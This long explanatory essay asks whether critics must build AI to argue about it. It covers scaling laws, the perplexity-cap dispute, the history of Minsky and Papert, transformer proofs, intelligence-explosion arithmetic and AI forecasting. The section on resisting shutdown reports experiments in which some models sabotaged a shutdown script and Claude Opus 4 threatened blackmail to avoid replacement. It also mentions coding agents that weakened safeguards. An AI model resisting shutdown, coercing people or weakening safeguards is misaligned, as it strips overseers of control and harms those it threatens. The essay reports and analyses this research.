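Most of the avoidable error is in the last term, which suggests that Gopher was too big for the amount of text it had learned from. A model with a quarter of the parameters, 70 billion, and 1.4 trillion tokens takes roughly the same amount of computing to train. For that model,

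L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind trained the model, named it Chinchilla, and found that it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.94, or about 7, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. According to the formula, halving the error from limited data requires about 12 times as much text, since 2^(1/0.28) ≈ 11.9.

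Finding the constants took hundreds of training runs and a lot of skill, but anyone with a calculator can now use them. Outsiders have also corrected them. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and a colleague recovered the data points from a graph in DeepMind's paper, refitted the formula, and showed that the published constants didn't match DeepMind's own data well. They needed statistics and some programming, but they hadn't trained any of the models.

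### Why the formula doesn't predict abilities

A scaling law predicts a model's average error over all kinds of text. It doesn't predict whether the next model will be able to do accounts or find security flaws, because very few tokens in the average have anything to do with either.

Abilities can also appear abruptly while the average improves smoothly. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If its accuracy per digit rises to 95%, that figure rises to about 60%. To someone who looks only at whole answers, the model seems to gain the ability suddenly.

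Something like this happened with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, as the independent writer Gwern Branwen described that year in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. OpenAI had correctly forecast that making the model far larger than its predecessor would continue to improve its performance, though most people, Branwen included, had expected otherwise. But GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, an ability that no formula for average loss had predicted.

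Loss is some guide to a model's abilities under controlled conditions. Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2024) trained models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same body of text and compared them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. But the researchers found that level by testing the models. When OpenAI released a graph of its models' losses in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it. If that sweeping claim is even roughly right, it applies to the people who trained the models as much as to their critics.

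### The dispute over perplexity

Companies train their models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The graph that caused the dispute showed measurements of models that had only been through pretraining.

Pachocki published it on 22 November. It gave the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of internal code that OpenAI had kept out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss started at about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematics problems once it fell to about 0.76. (The figures are lower than Chinchilla's partly because code is more predictable than prose.) Pachocki proposed that companies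 set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The suggested measure was Pachocki's perplexity.

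Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He is a former theoretical physicist who led the work at OpenAI that produced some of the first scaling laws for language models in 2020, so he is among the people best qualified on this subject. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change it by altering how they train or how they format the test. And a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

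He supported the first point with figures, some of which appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The index in the right-hand column is Anthropic's own measure of general capability.

| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. GPT-4o has nearly the same loss as o3 but scores 22 points lower. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

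People outside the laboratories had made most of these objections before Kaplan did. On 30 November the writer Zvi Mowshowitz named two obvious problems. Perplexity measures only pretraining, and companies that divide text into tokens differently get different scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, though they were nearly three years apart. Judged by this measure alone, OpenAI would have seemed to make almost no progress between 2023 and late 2025. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of how OpenAI took its measurements. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, since OpenAI had admitted that its test sample was small.

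Two days before Kaplan's reply, Larsen, Lifland and Westover showed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) how a company could cheat. A very capable model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every word containing one, so its perplexity is infinite and it would satisfy any limit. They expected auditors to catch a trick this crude, but thought they might miss a subtler version. They still thought the proposal would do some good.

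Pachocki had admitted several of the difficulties, including progress after pretraining and the comparison between companies. The two sides therefore agree on most of the technical facts. They disagree about whether a flawed limit is worth having, which depends partly on how companies would respond to one. Experience in training models helps with that question, and experience in regulating banks would also help.

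### Skill and access

Kaplan added Anthropic's own loss curve, which Mowshowitz could not have supplied. He could publish it because he works there, and a better programmer at a university could not have done so. Builders at leading companies often have both more technical skill than their critics and more access to internal data, and people tend to attribute both advantages to skill.

OpenAI had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief. For most of that time, an OpenAI accountant who had seen the graph would have known more about the trend than the best machine-learning engineer outside the company. Two days after Pachocki published the figures, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis fitted two straight lines to the figures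 and found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's staff could have anticipated this acceleration months earlier. They also had an internal model, which Pachocki included on the graph and METR left out of its fit.

Some people have the skill to analyze AI models but lack access to the leading companies' secret ones. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used open models, whose parameters are free to download, to estimate how much a perplexity cap would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that held for all models, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov needed no permission to do the analysis, but couldn't tell whether the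 result applied to the secret models. An employee of one of those companies might know, but might not be able to do the analysis.

Builders also have inside access only to their own company's work. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own private code, so Kaplan can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. He is an outsider to OpenAI's unreleased models, like the rest of us. An advantage that depends on secrets is also hard to use in a public argument. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, said in a 2025 interview that he had many opinions on how machines might learn as people do but couldn't discuss them freely. He may well know something important, but listeners can't evaluate it unless he shares it.

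Access and skill often go together, as a defender of the building requirement might point out, because companies hire skilled people and show them internal work. But if insiders are worth listening to because of their access, then the useful question for a speaker is what they have seen, and companies should be asked to publish more of it. Learning to program would do very little for a critic without that access.

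### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so it is no longer clear who counts as able to build software. If directing an AI agent counts, nearly anyone with a subscription qualifies. Requiring people to write the code themselves would start to exclude researchers at the companies that make the models.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how its research staff work, reports that by mid-August agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Attendance fell during the year at the office hours several teams held for colleagues whose experiments had broken, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

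In November OpenAI published a second report under the same title, with estimates of how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded an estimated 46% of the time in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they hand over, so the increase doesn't measure the agents' improvement alone. The figures would have risen even with the same agents if researchers had learned to pick tasks that agents are good at, but would understate the improvement if researchers had started handing over harder tasks.

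The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. That code has to be fast and reliable on thousands of chips at once. Some engineers can write it, but most people with an agent still can't. People also remain much better than agents at maintaining software over many years. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a July report on research software, treats long-term stewardship as essential even when agents do much of the programming.

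The other abilities that still set people apart have less to do with programming. According to OpenAI's September report, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention, so someone had to notice that the work was going wrong and know what to tell the agent.

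An experienced engineer is likely to be good at telling a real result from one caused by a bug, while a beginner using the same agent may accept the faulty result. But good experimental physicists and medical statisticians have also spent years telling real effects from mistakes in the apparatus. Requiring this kind of judgement is now easier to defend than requiring the ability to code, and it would qualify quite a few people who have never written any code.

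The change also affects what builders learn. Much of the case for listening to them is that they have spent time watching systems fail, but monitoring training runs for failures is among the tasks AI agents now do best. A researcher who reads an agent's summary of a failed run learns about the failure in much the same way an outsider would.

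## What can be argued about machine intelligence without building it

People worked out some of the most important facts about computers before there were any to experiment on. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She explained step by step how it could calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions that mathematicians often use. She also saw that a machine that manipulates symbols by rules could do more than arithmetic, and suggested that it might compose music if someone could express the relations between notes in the right form. Programmers got computers to compose music in the 1950s.

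Lovelace is better known for writing that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) treats this as an early expression of doubt about systems like today's language models. She was right that a computer follows its instructions, but the people who write the instructions for training a language model don't know what rules the model will end up using.

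In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that there are problems no computer can solve. The usual textbook version of the proof supposes that a checking program can always correctly predict whether any given program will stop or run forever on a given input. We could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. The contrary program runs forever if the prediction is that it would stop, and stops if the prediction is that it would run forever. When the contrary program is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts it will do. The checker is wrong in this case, so no checker that is always correct can exist.

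This proof applies to every later computer, because it relies only on the fact that a program is a finite list of rules. But a proof that machines can't do something counts against AGI only if people can do it. Until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s, nobody knew whether a program that searched for a counterexample would ever stop. The physicist Roger Penrose has used a related theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that people do have an advantage, because mathematicians can see the truth of statements that a given consistent system of rules can't prove. For that, mathematicians would have to know that their own reasoning is consistent, which is doubtful and doesn't follow from the theorem.

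Guerzhoy sorts arguments that language models can't reach human level into five kinds. The task might be impossible for any computer, or possible but far too slow. A network might be unable to represent the solution, or able to represent it but unable to learn it from a feasible amount of data. Or human language might not be a computation at all. Many arguments that seem to be of another kind turn out to be about learning. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller reported that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text. Soon afterwards GPT-3, also trained only on text, could do simple sums. People could test Bender and Koller's theory about what a model can learn from text only by training a larger model.

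### Four inequalities and an extra layer

The simplest neural network multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built machines of roughly this kind, called perceptrons, which learned by adjusting their weights. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, and Seymour Papert set out to prove what perceptrons can and can't do. In the introduction to their book *Perceptrons*, Minsky (1969) complained that people used words such as "parallel" and "local" so loosely that the machines they described belonged to "mythology rather than science".

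The best-known example is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the inputs x and y, their weights a and b, and the threshold t. The network outputs 1 when ax + by > t. To compute exclusive-or, it has to satisfy four conditions:

1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a > t.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b > t.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b ≤ t.

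Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. The first condition makes t zero or more, so 2t is at least as large as t, and therefore a + b > t. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights will work. A builder could not have established this by trying a million settings, because that would show only that those million failed.

Now suppose we add a layer. One unit, p, outputs 1 when x + y > 0.5, and another, q, outputs 1 when x + y > 1.5. A third unit receives only p and q and outputs 1 when p − q > 0.5.

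| x | y | p | q | p − q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This network computes exclusive-or. The proof doesn't apply to it, because the four inequalities describe a unit that receives x and y directly. The last unit here receives p and q, which have the same values when x and y are 1 and 0 as when they are 0 and 1. That leaves three cases, and so three inequalities, which the unit can satisfy.

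Minsky and Papert proved that a machine with a layer of detectors can't always tell whether the number of dark points in a picture is odd or even unless at least one detector sees every point. This mattered because researchers had hoped to use detectors that each see only part of the picture, which were cheaper to build. But the reviewer H. D. Block complained that their book covered a severely limited class of machines. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of simple units can compute any logical function, and Minsky and Papert knew this.

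Researchers lacked a good way to train several layers at once. Minsky and Papert had no theorem on that subject and offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology, but they labelled it as a judgement and asked other researchers to confirm or reject it. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method that works backwards from the output's error to adjust the weights in every layer, and engineers still train networks this way.

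Many researchers read Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* as a proof that neural networks were a dead end. According to *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter in an online course, the theorems were correct, but the field drew the wrong conclusion and almost abandoned neural networks for more than a decade. In a passage reproduced in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, Papert later retold the episode as a fairy tale about two sister sciences competing for the Defense Department's money, with himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White.

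Minsky made the bad guess even though he had built one of the first neural network machines in 1951. The guess also resembled the "unthinkable fallacy" that, the year before the book came out, Papert had accused Dreyfus of.

### Why writing out the steps helps a language model

Today's language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does an enormous number of calculations in parallel, but it can start only after the previous layer has finished. A transformer with 100 layers therefore does 100 rounds of calculation before it produces a token, whether the input is ten words or ten thousand.

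That is a problem for some tasks, such as finding the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps like "swap the first and fourth". A person makes the swaps one at a time. Combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, saves time, but a longer list still takes more rounds.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe earlier proofs, several of them their own, that a transformer can't solve every case of some problems if it has to answer immediately after reading the question. One such problem is telling whether a route connects two points on a map of one-way streets. Better training wouldn't help, because the proofs hold whatever the transformer's parameters are. They show that a circuit of fixed depth could do anything such a transformer does. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026),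 essentially all the known results place transformers that answer immediately within this class of fixed-depth circuits.

These proofs are weaker than the one about exclusive-or in two ways. They assume without proof that circuits of fixed depth can't solve certain problems, though most complexity theorists believe this. They also rule out only a transformer that works on inputs of every length. A large enough transformer could handle any list of up to 50 swaps, say, and still fail on longer ones.

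People who use language models had already got around the limit by having the model write out its working, known as a chain of thought. After each swap, the model can write down the new order of the cups. To continue, it needs to read only that order and the next swap.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much writing intermediate tokens helps. A transformer that writes t of them can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The tokens record what the machine has written on its tape, and the transformer looks up the latest entry for whichever position it needs. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the question, the transformer can solve the cups problem. If it grows only as the logarithm of the length, the gain is slight. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, such as the square or the cube, transformers can solve exactly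 the problems that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps that grows the same way. With no limit on the number of tokens, they can do anything a computer can do.

The proof assumes an idealised transformer with a small change to the standard design. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. It also doesn't reduce the computation that long chains of thought require. In a related result, *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes in more practical terms how intermediate tokens let a model with few layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need many more layers.

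A critic who cited the earlier proofs to argue that ChatGPT could never keep track of a long list of swaps would have repeated the mistake about perceptrons. To avoid it, the critic needed to know that models can write out their working, which researchers had published by 2022. People using the models found this solution first, and theorists later explained how much it could do.

### A claimed proof that nobody can train an AGI

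In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow so fast that nobody could ever do it for situations of realistic complexity. They also argue against "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it, or even necessary. They want to use computer science to study the mind without trying to build one, and offer their proof as an example.

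The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations paired with what people do in them. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. She has to find a program, no longer than some set limit, that picks human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance, but she doesn't have to succeed every time.

van Rooij and colleagues compare her task with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The puzzle is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has shown that it is intractable. But if Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, we could give it the puzzle's examples and test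 the program it produced. If the program beat chance, the first case would be true, and if it didn't, the second would be. That would solve an intractable puzzle efficiently, so they conclude that she can't have such a method.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, concludes that human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades, and calls existing systems "decoys". *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a later review by van Rooij and Guest, says that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning.

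In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found that the proof mistakenly changes the meaning of Dr. Ingenia's data. The paper containing the proof introduces the data as examples of human behaviour, but the proof itself allows any data that a computer could generate efficiently. The argument needs the second meaning because the puzzle's examples needn't look anything like human behaviour. However, a method that learns human behaviour well might be useless on those examples, in which case it wouldn't solve the puzzle and there would be no contradiction.

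Applying the proof to a different task shows that something is wrong with it. Guerzhoy imagines a machine learning to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey. The mathematics doesn't depend on the data being about people, so the same proof would show that no machine can learn this task, which is clearly false. The proof does establish that some data are too hard for any efficient learner, but computer scientists already knew that. For instance, no one expects a machine to learn to predict a cryptographic hash function, which engineers design to scramble its input beyond recognition.

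Defenders of the proof could reply that human behaviour really is that varied. People can follow almost any procedure with pen and paper, so some human behaviour might be as hard to predict as the output of a hash function. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include what people write on the paper. Deliberately leaving that out can make the task impossible, but for an uninteresting reason. Nobody can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key if the key isn't in the data. This doesn't show that human thought is beyond machines.

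Language models also provide evidence against the conclusion. Predicting what a person will write next is a way of predicting human behaviour, and models such as Chinchilla do it far better than chance. They also generally predict the next word better when they have more of the preceding text, which counts against one answer van Rooij and colleagues could give, that their theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex.

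A philosopher could have spotted the problem, since philosophers often look for words that change meaning partway through an argument. To confirm it, she would have needed to follow the proof in the appendix, which takes some knowledge of complexity theory but no experience training models. Six people wrote the paper, including computer scientists, cognitive scientists and a philosopher, so the mistake didn't come from a lack of technical training.

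Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is possible. A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and account for the fact that a learning method can suit a particular kind of data, as some neural networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if no efficient physical process could produce creatures that use language, then either an extraordinarily unlikely accident happened on Earth or mathematicians are wrong about which problems are intractable. This is a good reason to doubt any proof that human-level intelligence is out of reach for physical processes in general. It is weaker against the narrower claim that machines can't learn it from examples, because evolution didn't work from examples of human behaviour.

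In Rapaport's reconstruction, Landgrebe and Smith's argument that nobody can model the brain well enough assumes that emulating the human brain is the only way to engineer human-level intelligence. But a machine might do what people do by another method, just as two programs can sort the same list differently. Rapaport also notes that they say self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, although human drivers manage without it.

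Landgrebe and Smith have since answered other critics. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they argue that AI's rising test scores are unreliable because some of the questions appear in the models' training data and developers tune their models to the tests. This is a fair warning, and experience with training data would help someone judge how far it applies. But it can only weaken the evidence for progress. It doesn't show that AGI is impossible, and it can't explain how AI systems have proved conjectures that nobody had proved before.

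### Whether better machines would build better machines

People who expect powerful AI also argue from reasoning alone. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

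A machine that beats people at every intellectual activity would, by definition, beat them at designing machines. This is the first step in the argument for an intelligence explosion. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which can't be determined from a definition.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, thinks the difficulty of designing a mind rises quickly with its intelligence. In a passage quoted by Gwern, he supposes that the effort required is proportional to the square of that intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

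The 70% figure comes from dividing the square root of 2 by 2, which assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can design only a machine with an intelligence of 1. But in Naam's example the team has just built a machine with an intelligence of 2. If we start from there and give each generation the same amount of time, the results depend on how effort rises with intelligence:

| Effort needed to design a mind | 1st machine | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
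|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the square of its intelligence | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Proportional to its intelligence | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Proportional to the square root of its intelligence | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 |

In the first row, each machine is better than the last, but the gains shrink and intelligence never passes 4. Naam was therefore right that his assumption rules out an explosion, though wrong about the 70%. The third row is Good's explosion. Anyone can do these sums, but arithmetic can't establish which row describes the real world.

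The calculation also assumes that intelligence has a scale, on which one mind can be twice as intelligent as another. Keith Adams, an investor who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, objects to this kind of reasoning in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He argues that fears of AI rest on intuitions about a word with no technical definition, and that computational hardness would be a better foundation. Hardness does limit any machine, however clever. But human conquerors have been dangerous without solving intractable problems, and a machine could be too.

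Evidence about AI research bears more directly on Good's argument. OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish research tasks by themselves suggest that AI already does some of the work of improving AI, but they don't show whether the next improvement will be harder to find. To learn that, researchers would need to measure how much progress a given amount of work produces in each of several generations of models, while allowing for growth in computing power. People inside AI companies have by far the best data for this.

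### Reasons to resist being switched off

Another argument is that very different goals give a machine reasons to seek the same means. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro asked readers to imagine a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire more. A robot built to cure diseases would have the same two reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named this idea instrumental convergence.

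In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of it into a theorem. In a small example, an agent can go left, where it will be shut down, or right, where it can choose among three other outcomes. It cares only about where it ends up. If four different rewards are assigned to the four outcomes in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the cases, and going right is best in the other three quarters. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, avoiding shutdown is best 99% of the time.

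The theorem is correct and covers far more complicated environments than this one. But it requires an environment with the right kind of symmetry, and an agent that knows how that environment works and always makes the best choice. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to some agents that don't always choose best. The theorem also counts every assignment of rewards equally, whereas engineers choose rewards deliberately. If they reward a model for stopping when told to, they are picking one of the unusual cases. Turner himself has warned against treating the theorem as evidence about what trained networks will do.

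Guerzhoy's objection to the intractability proof applies here too. A theorem about a huge class of data or goals supports a conclusion about the real world only if the real data or goals resemble the rest of the class.

Experiments have begun to test whether AI models resist being shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs when it was told to allow the shutdown, and far more often when it wasn't. Researchers at Google DeepMind then repeated the test with clearer instructions that the shutdown took priority, and the models they tried stopped resisting, which suggests that those models had been confused about which instruction mattered more. Palisade later found that some other models still interfered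 with the shutdown when told not to.

In another experiment that year, Anthropic had models act as an email assistant at a fictional company. The assistant learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs of one version, and several other companies' models did so in most of theirs. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figures aren't an estimate of how often this would happen in real workplaces. Still, the models wrote out reasons roughly like those Omohundro had described, which is evidence that his idea can apply to trained systems.

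Omohundro's conceptual point, that being switched off interferes with most goals, has held up well. His argument also assumes that trained models have goals stable enough to plan around, and that training won't give them a stronger goal of cooperating. Both premises are uncertain. When OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards in 2026, they might have been removing an obstacle to their task, or repeating a shortcut that training had rewarded. Telling which would require the agents' records and probably further experiments.

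### The engineer's objection

Many engineers distrust this way of arguing and say that nobody builds a machine by having the best argument. Engineers trade cost against speed, heat and reliability, and small details that an essayist would skip often decide whether the machine works. Dettmers similarly complains in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that people who argue about AGI and superintelligence often overlook the physical reality of computation.

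Suppose a language model has 30 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes of memory. Producing a token takes about two calculations per parameter, or 60 billion in all. Nvidia's H100 chip can do nearly a thousand trillion calculations a second, so someone working from that figure might expect the model to produce about 16,000 tokens a second for a single user. But the chip also has to read all 60 billion bytes from memory for every token, and it can read only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, which limits it to at most 56 tokens a second. An essay that relied on the first figure would overstate the model's speed by a factor of nearly 300.

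The objection is strong against anyone who predicts how fast or cheaply AI will improve. Someone who knows nothing about computer memory could easily predict a date for Good's intelligence explosion that the hardware couldn't meet. The objection has no force against Turing's proof, which doesn't depend on any particular hardware, and little force against the claim that a chess robot can't win after someone has switched it off.

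Once an engineer has pointed out the memory problem, however, other people can use it in their arguments and ask how permanent it is. Engineers already work around it by producing answers for many users each time they read the parameters, by storing each parameter in fewer bytes, or by designing models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The limit of 56 applies to one chip running one model in one way. An engineer who treated it as a limit on AI in general would make the same kind of mistake as the critics who thought Minsky and Papert had discredited neural networks.

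### Szilard and Rutherford

Supporters of armchair reasoning have a favourite example, a story the computer scientist Stuart Russell often tells. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's most famous nuclear physicist, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while walking in London.

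Szilard started from the fact that a neutron has no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another reaction, and the number of reactions would double at every step. After 81 doublings there would be about 2.4 × 10²⁴ reactions, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, and in December 1942 he was part of the team in Chicago that ran the first nuclear reactor.

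Rutherford's mistake is a good warning against accepting an expert's word that something will never happen. He had spent his life doing nuclear experiments, and the neutron had been discovered in his laboratory the year before his prediction. He was right about the method he was discussing, firing charged particles at atoms, because nearly all the particles miss. But he was wrong to extend that conclusion to methods nobody had tried.

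But the story doesn't show that outsiders can out-argue builders. Szilard had a doctorate in physics and had designed refrigerators with Albert Einstein, so he would meet most versions of the building requirement. People also retell the story because he was right, and they rarely mention the inventors who thought they had found a revolutionary source of energy and were wrong.

Szilard's reasoning on the walk also left out the most important fact, which element could sustain a chain reaction. He suspected beryllium and later indium, but neither worked. By December 1938 he was so discouraged that he told the British Admiralty, which was keeping his patent secret, that it might as well withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who weren't looking for a chain reaction, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first clear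 sign that uranium atoms could split.

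## Whether people who build AI predict it better

Collecting many forecasts from people who build AI and people who don't, then checking which came true, is a better test than single stories like Szilard's. Researchers have been doing something like this since 2012, mostly to learn when AGI might arrive. Their results also bear on the third premise of the building requirement, that people without a builder's knowledge are wrong too often to be worth listening to.

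### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reported that experts and non-experts make much the same predictions about when AI will arrive. People have cited the result ever since, usually against the experts. Armstrong and Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the person had given a range. Of the 62 predictions they counted as expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert. Graphs of the two groups looked almost the same, and so did a graph of 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

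They had expected experts to do badly. Psychologists have found that people develop good judgement in work where they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Someone who predicted in 1970 that AI would match people by 1990 had to wait twenty years to learn whether that one prediction was right.

*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explained that the comparison rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, found that no column in the published data divided people into experts and non-experts. Several columns recorded how each person had reached their prediction, and one was headed "expert authority". It seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An AI researcher who did give reasons was therefore counted among the "non-experts". Rodney Brooks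 and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist behind AIXI, was counted as a non-expert, and the magazine journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the group each person belonged to.

| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
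|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look different, but we can conclude very little from the table. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" and didn't give the size of each group. The smallest groups that would produce these percentages have 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, and those sizes also reproduce his overall percentages. If they are right, the 13% in the last row is one prediction out of eight. The table also shows only what people predicted, not who was right. Nor is the difference simply between builders and everyone else, since the AGI researchers gave dates much closer to the futurists' than to those of other AI researchers.

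The 2012 result was an error, so it can't support the claim that experts have no special knowledge, though the correction doesn't show that they have any.

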